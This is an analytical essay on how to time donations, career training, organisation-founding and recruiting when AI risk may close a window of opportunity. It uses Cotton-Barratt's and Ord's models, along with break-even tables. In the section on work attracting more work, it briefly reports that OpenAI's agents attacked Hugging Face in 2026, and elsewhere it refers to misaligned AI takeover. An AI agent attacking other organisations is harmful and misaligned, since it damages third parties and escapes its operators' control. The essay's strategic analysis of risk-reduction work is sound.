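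A residual value of one half gives the same number. Imagine that the window is certain to be of the closing kind, with a five-year median, but that money keeps half its usefulness after the closing. There is a 50% chance of losing half the value, which makes an average loss of 25%. In the previous case there was a 25% chance of losing everything, and that is also an average loss of 25%. In general, the value of waiting is

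G × (1 − *q* × *p* × (1 − *r*)),

where *q* is the chance that the window is of the closing kind, *p* is the chance that a window of that kind closes during the wait, and *r* is the residual value. If *r* is greater than 1/G, waiting pays even when the window is certain to close. With a G of 1.42, that means a residual value above about 70%. A campaigner who could still get most of what she wants by amending a law later has no need to hurry over the first draft.

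If the window is still open after five years, the value of waiting another five differs between the two cases. Where the engineer was unsure what kind of window she faced, the fact that it is still open is evidence that it doesn't close. The chance that it is the closing kind has fallen from one half to one third, and waiting another five years is worth 1.18. In the case with the residual value, she has learned nothing new, and waiting another five years is still worth 1.06.

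Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied how to discount a reward when the risk of losing it is uncertain. If that risk, or hazard, is constant and known, the discount rate is constant. If it is constant but unknown, Dasgupta and Maskin explain, a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard, so the appropriate discount rate falls. But survival gives no such reassurance when the hazard is known, so a window with a well-established closing rate of 14% a year is no safer for having stayed open since 2020.

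### Known deadlines and changing rates

If the engineer knows exactly when the window will close, the closing rate is zero until then, and she should wait until one lead time before the deadline, as long as G is still growing. With a deadline in five years and a lead time of one year, she can wait four years and do 1.32 units of good. If five years is only the median and the closing rate is constant, the same four-year wait does 0.76 units of good in expectation. People often say "we have about five years" in both situations, but she should wait in the first and act now in the second.

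Lead times are hard to judge. In a passage that Aird quotes, Toby Ord compared some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be in place before work on the next can start, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was unsure how far ahead such work needs to begin, and noted that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most.

Starting somewhat early is sensible in any case. At 7% a year, starting a month too soon loses about 0.6% of the value, while starting a month too late may lose all of it. Official deadlines can also move. The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk systems, so someone who had waited until the last useful moment before the old date would have gained time by luck.

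If the closing rate rises over time, the best time to stop waiting is when it reaches the net growth rate. Suppose the closing rate starts at 1% a year and climbs by one percentage point each year, while net growth stays at 7%. The two rates are equal after six years, and waiting until then is worth 1.20 times as much as acting now. A twelve-year wait is worth the same as acting now, and any shorter wait is worth more. A nine-year wait therefore passes the threshold 1 − 1/G, even though it is three years too long. The threshold only compares one particular wait with acting today, so finding the best wait requires comparing growth with the closing rate year by year.

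If the rate of closure falls over time, a medium wait can be the worst choice. Suppose the window has a 50% chance of never closing and a 50% chance of closing with a median of three years. Waiting four years is then worth 0.92, but waiting ten years is worth 1.11. The engineer should either act at once or wait a long time, because most of the danger comes early and a medium wait exposes her to it without giving the money long to grow. The long wait is mainly a bet that the window will never close, since there is about a 90% chance of that if it is still open after ten years.

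Nobody knows how the rate will change. Huang and colleagues made this point about retirees, whose chance of dying can change unexpectedly with a new treatment or an epidemic. Their numerical experiments suggest that allowing for such surprises makes relatively little difference to how much a retiree should consume. It makes sense for a donor to repeat the comparison when the forecasts change, since she can reverse a decision to wait as long as the window is open.

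### Why large funders should split their money

The threshold rests on the assumption that the tenth dollar does as much good as the first. Tannira and Bettencourt show that, in that case, all the money should be spent on the single best date. If returns diminish within each period, it is better to spread the spending so that an extra dollar would do as much good at one date as at any other. Aird gives the example of biological risk, where the first $100 million that donors spend in a year can sustain the most cost-effective efforts, and the next $100 million can't achieve as much.

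To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a funder has to spend four times as much in a given period to do twice as much good. The window has a five-year median, and all the growth in G is growth in money. With constant returns, waiting would be worth 0.71 and the funder should spend everything now. With these diminishing returns, the best plan is to spend about 74% now and keep 26% for five years' time. It does 16% more good on average than spending everything at once, even though there is an even chance that the second part will come too late. (How to spread spending over many years is the subject of a separate set of models.)

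The engineer and a large foundation could agree on every forecast and still be right to follow different plans. Her savings are tiny compared with the whole field's budget, so her last dollar does about as much good as her first and she has little reason to split the money between now and later. A foundation that supplies a third of the field's money has a strong reason to split it, because each extra dollar it spends at one time does less good than the one before.

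### Time-limited tasks and a yearly income

So far the engineer has been deciding what to do with a fixed sum. Most people also have an income, which changes the order in which they should do things.

Suppose two projects cost $1 million each. Project A would do 10 units of good and will always be available. Project B would do 8 units and is available only this year. A donor with a single $1 million should choose A. If she receives $1 million every year, she can do B now and A next year, for a total of 18 units. Doing A first would mean losing B. So a time-limited project can be worth doing first even if it is less valuable.

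However, this compares B followed by A with A followed by nothing, when she will have another $1 million to spend next year whichever she does first. If her next-best option then is worth 6, doing A first gives 16 and B first is still better. If A can use another $1 million equally well next year, funding A twice gives 20 and she should skip B. The argument therefore works only if A can be finished, or at least if its returns fall sharply after the first $1 million. Poverty charities could put both years' money to good use, so the fact that relieving global poverty will still be worthwhile next year isn't a reason to fund something less effective this year.

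A may also lose value if she delays it. If a year's delay reduces A's value by 5%, doing B first gives 8 + 9.5 = 17.5, which is still more than the 16 from doing A first. If the loss is 25%, doing B first gives 15.5, so she should do A first. Doing B first is better when B's advantage over next year's fallback, here 8 − 6 = 2, is larger than what A loses by waiting.

A steady supply of urgent tasks weakens the argument further. If a project as good as B comes up every year, next year's fallback is worth 8, and the donor loses nothing by missing this year's B. If she always funds the expiring project first, she may never get to A. The order also stops mattering if she can borrow against next year's income or persuade someone else to fund one project now.

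People receive working time much as they receive income, but they can't save it for later. If the engineer could spend a year either helping with a bill before the current Congress or writing a software tool that researchers will need just as much afterwards, she should probably start with the bill. She should start with the tool if someone equally capable is ready to replace her on the bill and nobody else would write the tool.

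## Whether to prepare for an early deadline or a late one

The catastrophe the engineer wants to prevent could come early or late, and different work would help in each case. She could write tests for the kind of AI model companies sell today, which would be useful if dangerous AI arrives in three years but perhaps worthless if it arrives in 2050. Or she could help start a university department, which would train hardly anyone before an early deadline.

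In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015), then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that preparing for an early arrival of AI may be the better choice even for someone who thinks a late one is more likely. If AI comes soon, he reasoned, fewer people will have tried to make it safe, and they will have had less time. If this work has diminishing returns, an extra year of it should count for more in the early scenario, possibly by enough to outweigh that scenario's lower probability. Only people working now can help with an early arrival, while those who have not yet joined the field could still help with a late one.

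He defined "soon" as roughly human-level AI arriving within twenty years of 2015, or by 2035, and "later" as it arriving in the fifty years after that. He left out longer timelines because today's work would probably matter less in those cases.

### The first model

Cotton-Barratt compares a little extra work on each scenario by multiplying three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon).

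Relevance is how useful today's work will be compared with work done just before AI arrives. It tends to be lower for the later scenario because distant needs are harder to foresee. Total work is all the work anyone does on the problem before the solution is needed, including work not yet started. The third ratio has "later" on top because, in the model, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work.

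The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives the reasoning behind 1/*x*. Imagine a problem that stays completely unsolved until people have put in a fixed but unknown amount of work. Suppose that amount lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each of the four orders of magnitude in that range is equally likely. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much work, so an extra researcher-year does about ten times as much good when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

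If the amount of work needed lies between *a* and *b*, the chance of success after *x* units is ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). This chance rises linearly with the logarithm of *x*, so each additional unit adds about 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*a*)). In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points at a total of 100 and 0.011 points at 1,000.

The term ln(*b*/*a*) measures how unsure we are about the difficulty. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that the wider this uncertainty is, the less likely it is that anyone's extra effort will be what solves the problem. The term matters less when comparing two scenarios. Cotton-Barratt notes that even if the difficulty of one problem were spread over six orders of magnitude and that of the other over three, the comparison would change by only a factor of two, so he left the term out of his simple model.

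For the other inputs he asked researchers at his institute. The last row of this table belongs to his second model.

| Input | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance, soon ÷ later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work, later ÷ soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the median estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one, even though the median respondent thought AI was between four and five times as likely to come later.

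### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that your work today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so his second model goes to the other extreme. In it, the work already done on each scenario drives exponential growth, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher until the deadline.

With logarithmic returns, raising the total work by 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline falls. The value of extra work therefore depends on how hard it is to raise the total by 1%, which depends on how much work people have done so far. The value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one becomes the probability ratio times the last row of the table, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. This result requires the growth to continue until AI arrives, however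 late that is, which Cotton-Barratt thought unrealistic and too favourable to the later scenario. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

A third possibility is that work today reduces the work others do. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, compares safety effort to a thermostat. Warning signs worry companies and governments, so they put more into safety. The warning signs then become rarer, people worry less and effort falls again. If that is right, an engineer who quietly fixes a visible fault may also remove somebody else's reason to act. Others take time to adjust their effort, though, so this would probably offset more of the work aimed at a late deadline than of the work aimed at an early one.

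### How far to trust the 2015 figures

Five to eight guesses from one institute are weak evidence. Combining the lowest figure for each input, and then the highest, gives a range of 0.12 to 153 in the first model and 0.17 to 17 in the second. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He claimed only that the two kinds of work were unlikely to differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and that the early scenario perhaps deserved more attention than it was getting.

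The factor of ten for total work is also harder to estimate than it looks. An extra unit of work is worth 1/*x*, so when *x* is uncertain, we have to average 1/*x* rather than *x*, as Cotton-Barratt points out. Suppose the early scenario will certainly receive 1 unit of work, while the late one will receive either 2 or 18 with equal chance. The late scenario receives 10 on average, but an extra unit there is worth as much as if the total were 3.6. Most of that extra unit's value comes from the possibility that interest in AI safety fades and hardly anyone does the work.

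The probabilities are now out of date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. For someone with views like his, AI by 2035 and AI in the following fifty years are about equally likely. Changing the probability ratio from 0.22 to 1 and keeping everything else the same gives 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, so both now favour the early scenario.

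But the other inputs have also changed since 2015. Ord says that pleas for work aimed at very short timelines are now much more common than pleas for work aimed at long ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much work each scenario has received, but suppose the early one has now received three times as much as the late one. The last input then falls from 3 to one third, and the second model favours the later scenario by three to one. The first model's conclusion is harder to reverse. With equal probabilities and a relevance ratio of 1.5, it favours early work unless the early scenario will end up with more than one and a half times as much work as the late one.

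### When the deadline is too close

If someone could prove that dangerous AI will arrive next Tuesday, an hour spent preparing for it would almost certainly be wasted. Yet the reasoning above implies that the hour should be extremely valuable, because hardly anyone will have prepared for that date.

Aird made this exception in his survey for Convergence Analysis. His example is AI alignment research designed for extremely short timelines, where people may have little chance of success whatever they do.

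This can happen in two ways. The engineer's contribution may not be ready, because her software takes a year to build and the deadline is in six months. She can solve this lead-time problem by choosing quicker work. Or her contribution may be ready, but everything else that success requires is not. A model with logarithmic returns can't represent this second case well, because it always treats the first few researcher-years within the plausible range as the most valuable.

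If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as work accumulates, the same work can do more good in one scenario than in the other. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is named after. On this curve, each unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Effort that doubles the odds raises a 1% chance of success to 2%, but a 30% chance to 46%. The slope of the curve is proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*), where *Q* is the current chance of success. This product is 0.0099 at 1% and 0.21 at 30%, so if the two scenarios are equally likely, a small amount of work does about 21 times as much good in the one with a 30% chance of success.

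An S-shaped curve is steepest at 50% and flatter on both sides, so it does not always weaken the case for preparing for the early scenario. The table again assumes the scenarios are equally likely.

| Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Value of early work ÷ value of late work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 90% | 2.3 |

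Someone who thinks people will solve the problem if they have until 2050 should work on the early scenario even with this curve, because more work would add little in the late one. The hopeless-deadline exception applies to people who think success is unlikely in general and nearly impossible by an early deadline.

### Which curve is right?

Much of the disagreement is about how the returns to work change as more of it is done. If returns are logarithmic, the first work adds the most, so the fact that hardly anyone has worked on an early deadline is a reason to work on it. On the lower half of an S-shaped curve, the same fact is a reason not to, because work adds little until a good deal of other work is in place. Two people can therefore agree on when AI will arrive and how little preparation there has been, but disagree about whether to prepare for an early deadline.

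The shapes can also be combined. If the curve is S-shaped when drawn against the logarithm of total work, its slope is proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*)/*x*, so both effects count. With the values in the first row of the table, if the late scenario receives ten times as much work, early work is worth 10/21 of late work, or a little under half. The 2015 relevance ratio of 1.5 raises this to about 0.7, close enough to even that the engineer could reasonably choose based on her own skills.

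The best evidence about the shape of the returns would be a careful account of how much work success might take. An S-shaped curve fits a problem whose difficulty people know fairly well. If it will take between 900 and 1,100 researcher-years and there is time for only 200, one more will not help. Logarithmic returns fit a problem that might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. As a rough test for this case, the Global Priorities Project suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should seem more than 30% likely to contain the answer. One could ask alignment researchers how much work they think their problem will take. If most were confident of the answer to within a factor of ten, the case for logarithmic returns would be much weaker.

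Whether an early deadline can be met also depends on fixed requirements. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another, repetitive part that is known to take 1,000 units, so 500 units can't be enough however brilliantly the work is done. If safe AI requires every leading company to rebuild the security of its data centres, and that takes three years, then a two-year deadline is too short for any plan that depends on the rebuilding. A list of such requirements, with the time each one takes, would be more informative than a general feeling that there isn't enough time.

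*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that anyone who claims one cause is 100 times less tractable than another must think that nobody has a feasible plan for the less tractable one, that the other is unusually tractable, or that returns are far from logarithmic. A twenty-fold penalty on early deadlines is a smaller claim, but anyone who makes it should also be able to give a reason. Usually the reason is that nobody has a feasible plan for meeting the early deadline, and it would no longer hold if someone came up with one.

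It also helps to know whether a partial solution is useful. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* contrasts cash transfers to very poor people, which each help even if no more follow, with a railway that is useless until it is finished. Some AI safety work is like the cash transfers. A test that catches one dangerous behaviour is useful even if nobody ever solves alignment in general, so this kind of work doesn't need a large initial effort before it starts to help.

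There is some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites data on drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in an industry's costs as it produces more) and historical research progress. But his law is about fields made up of many separate problems, where researchers can get the easy results first, so it is weaker evidence about a single problem that people must solve completely by a deadline.

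A reliable estimate of *Q* may not be enough to determine the slope. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* describes a campaigner who gives a policy even odds of passing. In one version, a council will vote and could go either way. In the other, the mayor has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying council members seems far more useful in the first version. Similarly, a 30% chance of surviving a late arrival of AI could mean that people's efforts will decide the outcome, or that the problem is either easy or impossible and we don't know which. In the second case, the gain from trying to raise that chance could be much smaller than the table suggests.

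### What success is worth, and who is working

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat solving the problem as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) drops that assumption. It compares how good the future would be, if people avoided an AI takeover, in three worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two contributors made separate estimates, and both rated the 2035 world highest, at 29% and 54% above the 2027 world. They thought that a very early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people seize control, and that a very late one gives authoritarian countries more influence.

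If she trusts these figures, the engineer should prefer the early scenario only if she can reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in the late one. That ratio is small compared with the factor of ten for total work, though it could tip a close comparison. The contributors call their numbers "illegible guesses" and say that estimating on another day could have changed which scenario came out best.

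They argue that which deadline to prepare for depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably do the most good in the early scenario, where skilled people are scarcer than money. Funders may do more in the 2035 scenario, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start projects or train staff. They advise people who want to improve the future beyond avoiding a takeover to look even further ahead, to timelines of ten years or more.

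### Dividing the work

People can split their effort between scenarios. Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at different arrival dates, rather than a single strategy for all of them. Diminishing returns support this, since each person who moves to the early scenario makes it a little less neglected.

Dividing work equally between an early and a late deadline can mean working only on the early one at first. Suppose 60 researchers think AI is equally likely to arrive in eight years or in sixteen. If returns are logarithmic, nobody else will join them, and work for one date is useless for the other, the best plan is to do equal amounts of work for each date. All 60 should therefore spend the first eight years on the early scenario and, if AI hasn't arrived, the next eight on the late one. If half of them worked on each from the start, the late scenario would end up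 with three times as much work as the early one, because all 60 would work on it after the first eight years. The example doesn't apply to work that can't wait, such as founding a research field, which may need those first eight years even if AI comes late.

A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier quantifies such a portfolio. It starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then weights each period by how much difference extra work could make in it. Work aimed at the years before 2029 counts three times as much as work aimed at 2029 to 2036, and work aimed at later years counts a third as much.

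| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The weights account for almost all of the shift towards early dates. They come from a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they may be totally wrong. With weights of 1.5 and two thirds instead of 3 and one third, the first period's share would be 24% and the last period's 28%.

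Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far, betting on an early arrival instead of only hedging against it. Speaking to Wiblin in August 2026, he agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still argued for a balanced portfolio.

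### If the early date passes

It can be embarrassing to prepare for an early deadline and see nothing happen. Cotton-Barratt imagined someone who rightly gives AI a 1% chance of coming soon and spends twenty years preparing for it. In most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't come soon, people will look back and think that the chance was effectively zero and the work was a waste. He expected fear of this embarrassment to keep people from working on early scenarios, leaving those scenarios even more neglected. But he also saw that a large, confident effort could look silly if nothing happened on schedule, and make it harder to get attention for AI that arrives later.

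Ord expects some complaints in 2027 that the events in the scenario *AI 2027* haven't happened. He says most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining. If the complaints are widely accepted, people concerned about AI risk could have less influence in the 2030s, when they may need it most.

This cost belongs in the comparison. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an early arrival, and a campaign built around it would raise the chance of success in that case by one percentage point. If the date passes, the campaigners' lost credibility lowers the chance of success in the late case by 0.3 points. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09 points, where it would have been 0.30 without the damage. (These figures are again only for illustration.)

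Most of the damage comes from how campaigners describe the date, and Cotton-Barratt thought it should be possible to guard against it. The engineer can write tests for current models without making a prediction that could embarrass her. A campaigner who needs to mention a year can publish how likely she thinks it is that the deadline will come by then, and what she plans to do if it doesn't. In this example, there is a 70% chance that it won't.

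## Which investments pay off before the deadline

The engineer may be more useful after a few years of training, whichever deadline she prepares for. Training, founding an organisation and recruiting other people are all near-term investments. They take time away from the problem, so they are worth doing only if the window stays open long enough afterwards.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work to reduce risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He found one general reason to work later and four reasons to do particular kinds of work early.

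### Ord's five considerations

Ord's reason for working later is nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that another risk mattered more, that she should have worked on regulating AI research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

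Course setting is a reason to start early, as in the earlier example of a movement that trains specialists when it needs generalists. Changing course can pay even before a close deadline, because a few people do the work and many benefit. If five people in a field of 1,000 spend a year finding a way to make everyone else 1% more productive, the field recovers the lost time within about six months. (The numbers are invented.)

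Self-improvement covers anything that permanently raises what a person or organisation can do and needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. A student who takes a degree early in her career has more years to use it. Ord thought that lowering the risk of collapse was particularly important for organisations.

Growth means spending an hour now to get more hours later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Movement building (persuading others to give time or money to the cause) can grow by more than 10% a year, because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later. He expected growth to level off once the people easiest to interest had joined, and he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values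 or fall apart.

The last consideration is serial depth, the skyscraper problem from the discussion of lead times. Ord was less certain of it than of the others.

He concluded that people should first concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most of the direct work later. Money, influence and committed supporters can help against many different threats, so the difficulty of foreseeing the threat hardly reduces their value. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He had no data for either figure, and hoped that others would build quantitative models.

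Ord also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a recent survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. If the research becomes ten times as valuable over 25 years, at a steady rate, then by the break-even rule waiting is better only if the median time to closing is more than about seven and a half years. Someone with a shorter timeline than that could accept Ord's tenfold figure and still do the research now.

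Nearsightedness also matters less as a threat gets closer. An engineer who tests the AI models of 2026 for dangerous behaviour can examine the models themselves, whereas in 2014 she would have had to guess what they would be like.

Even in 2014, Ord made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, earn academic respect or give a movement something to raise money for. An early commenter on the essay went further, saying that in his experience interesting research attracts people who want to do research themselves, unlike talk about research, which attracts people who like to talk. He also pointed out that a movement may disband, or its members lose interest, before their preparations become useful. In a postscript to a later copy of the essay, Ord added Cotton-Barratt's argument that early deadlines are more neglected. He accepted that this could be a large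 effect, and a reason to do more research early than his five considerations suggested.

### How much an investment must multiply output

Suppose the engineer can do 1 unit of good a year if she starts work on the problem now. Or she can train for *L* years, doing no good during that time, and then do *M* units a year.

If the window closes at a constant rate *h*, it stays open for 1/*h* more years on average, so starting now is worth 1/*h*. The chance that it is still open when she finishes training is e^(−*hL*). If it is, she can again expect 1/*h* years of work, because with a constant rate a window is no closer to closing for having been open longer. Training is therefore worth *M* × e^(−*hL*)/*h*, and it is the better choice if

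*M* > e^(*hL*) = 2^(*L*/*m*),

where *m* is the median time to closing. Every extra *m* years of training doubles the *M* she needs.

| Median time to closing | *M* needed after 3 years of training | *M* needed after 10 years of training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| 10 years | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 1.52 | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | about 10 |

The engineer's 37% chance of closure by January 2030 implies a median of about five years until closure, if the rate stays constant. To offset the risk that the window closes while she trains, three years of training would have to make her one and a half times as productive, which is a modest gain for a beginner. So she could be right to spend her savings on the problem this year but train for the next three, because her skills may grow much faster than her money.

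A ten-year investment can be worthwhile even when the median time until the window closes is three years, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the window will still be open after ten years, with several more years to come. If the window will close in exactly *D* years, there is no such chance, and training is worthwhile only if *M* > *D*/(*D* − *L*). With a deadline in five years, three years of training must multiply her output by more than 2.5 to be worthwhile, and ten years of training is useless.

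Besides a constant closing rate, the rule assumes that the engineer does nothing useful during training, that the gain from training is certain and lasts as long as the window does, and that a year's work is worth the same at any time before the window closes and nothing afterward.

Investment is harder to justify under some changes to these assumptions. If people retire after a 40-year career, a ten-year investment with a 30-year median has to multiply yearly output by 1.52, rather than 1.26 without retirement. Crowding has a similar effect. If newcomers reduce the value of a year's work by 10% annually, three years of training with a five-year median requires an *M* of 2.1.

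An investment needs a smaller *M* to pay off if the closing rate falls over time, because a window that is still open after the riskier early years can be expected to stay open longer than the simple rule assumes. If the arrival of the Automated Coder closes the window, Halstead's forecast implies a closing rate of 24% a year until 2030, followed by a drop to 13%. At 24%, a five-year investment would need an *M* of 3.8. If the rate then drops to 13% and stays there, an *M* of 2.2 is enough.

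### Short courses and doctorates

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advises people to plan their careers over at least five to ten years, even if they expect AGI sooner. He says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) that what matters is when a person can have the most impact, and that there may still be useful things to do after AGI arrives. He thinks shorter timelines are a reason to put less weight on career capital (skills, connections, credentials and character), but not to ignore it. He argues that if a year of training made someone 20% more productive, they would make up for the lost time in roughly four or five years, so the training would be worth doing even with a five-year horizon.

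This is slightly too generous. A 20% gain takes five years to make up for a lost year, so the training breaks even six years after it starts. If the deadline is fixed at five years, she would do 4.8 years' worth of work with the training and 5 without it. If the window's chance of closing is instead constant over time, the training is worthwhile when the median time to closing is above 3.8 years. Todd's conclusion is safer for the larger gains he also mentions, such as those from retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. At a 50% gain, a year of training breaks even with a fixed deadline three years away.

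Some people need much less than a year. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd described a common route into AI safety that takes months: taking an introductory course, talking to people at organisations that might hire you, applying widely, and doing a small project to show them. To be worthwhile, three months spent this way need to raise later output by only about 6%, even if the median time to closing is three years. Whether the engineer gets a job at the end matters far more than the deadline, and Todd admits that many of these posts attract a lot of applicants. He suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

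According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, exceptionally talented people have switched from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others may need several years to prepare. A strong software engineer can apply for some research jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. For one such job, Google DeepMind's rough test was whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Our engineer should probably apply, or try the test, before committing to three years of preparation. She would lose a few months at most, and might find that she doesn't need the training.

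A doctorate is a much bigger commitment. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says one takes three to seven years, depending on the country. With a five-year median, it would have to multiply her output by 1.5 to 2.6. The essay advises people who mainly want skills or credibility to consider direct work instead. It argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety care more about evidence of good work than about degrees, and that people usually get more contact with a manager at a company or non-profit than with a supervisor at a university.

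On the other hand, the 80,000 Hours guide says that leading research is probably more valuable than contributing to someone else's. It also reports that the vast majority of research leads, who choose projects and direct teams, have a doctorate. That doesn't show that the doctorate made them good leads, since people who can direct research may be more likely to get one.

The value of training also depends on what the engineer would otherwise do. Suppose that a five-year doctorate would triple her present output. If her output would otherwise stay the same, the doctorate is worthwhile when the median is more than 3.2 years. But if she would learn enough at work for her output to rise steadily to twice its present level over the same five years, the doctorate is worthwhile only when the median is more than about 6.6 years. Comparing her output after training with her present output ignores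 what she would learn at work, so it makes long training look better than it is.

Todd makes a similar comparison when advising new graduates. He says someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate, so a young person may do better to bet on AI arriving slightly later. A tenfold gain after ten years would just about justify the wait even with a three-year median. But most graduates who enter government do not become that influential. If one in ten became ten times as useful and the rest only one and a half times, the average gain would be 2.35, and ten years of preparation would be worthwhile only if the median were above about eight years. Todd also advises people who are already established to concentrate on the near term, which is easier to accept because they have less to gain from further preparation.

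Ord now gives a similar defence of slow projects, although he worries more than he did in 2014 that time may be short. In *Broad Timelines*, he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time once she took AI timelines into account. One commenter on the essay, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, disagreed and thought that most people should focus on short timelines. In his view, work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well to an early one. If he is right, a slow project has to be better than work that keeps some of its value whether AI comes early or late.

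### Founding organisations and recruiting

The best-documented lead times for founding something come from people whose projects succeeded. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When Ord first met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, a term Ord didn't know. Hundreds of people now work in it. 80,000 Hours began with a talk to about 24 people at Oxford in 2010. Todd says about six of them eventually changed their lives completely.

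These cases show that slow projects can produce very large gains within 10 to 20 years. They do not show how often this happens, because essays about timing rarely mention founders whose organisations folded after two years.

Ord's books are a more modest example. He wasn't sure he should write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He is now glad he did, since he often meets people working on the biggest risks who say it inspired them. Another book would need about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five. The book would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, so to be worth writing it has to be only 1.25 times as good as something he could finish immediately. Someone who put the chance at one in two would need it to be twice as good.

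A founder should count only the work that would not happen without her. If she hires ten researchers who would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere, she has added only what they gain from working together, not ten times her own output. She adds much more if she brings in people who would otherwise have spent their careers on advertising software.

The same question applies to Ord's figure of a hundred hours of labour from one hour of movement building. Suppose the figure is right, and that the recruits start work after three years and spread the hundred hours evenly over forty-year careers. If the median time until the window closes is 30 years, about 61 of those hours fall before it closes, on average. With a five-year median only 12 do, and with a three-year median about 5. Recruiting still beats an hour of direct work in every case, provided the recruits' hours are as useful as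 the recruiter's. If the true figure is ten hours, recruiting only just breaks even with a five-year median and does worse than direct work with a three-year one.

Recruiters can improve these odds by looking for people who could start soon. An experienced engineer or civil servant who joins the field next year and works full time can do far more before an early deadline than a promising schoolchild, even if the schoolchild would contribute more over a lifetime. But the field must also have jobs for the people it attracts. 80,000 Hours says a shortage of managers already makes it hard to get jobs in technical AI safety. While the shortage lasts, training one manager may add more than recruiting several beginners.

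By the earlier break-even rule, growth that compounds outpaces a closing window if its doubling time is shorter than the median time to closing. A movement growing by 20% a year doubles in 3.8 years. Money earning 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so investment income alone rarely justifies waiting for an AI deadline. (Some grants also prepare the field to absorb much larger sums later, which is part of the dispute over donors' savings.)

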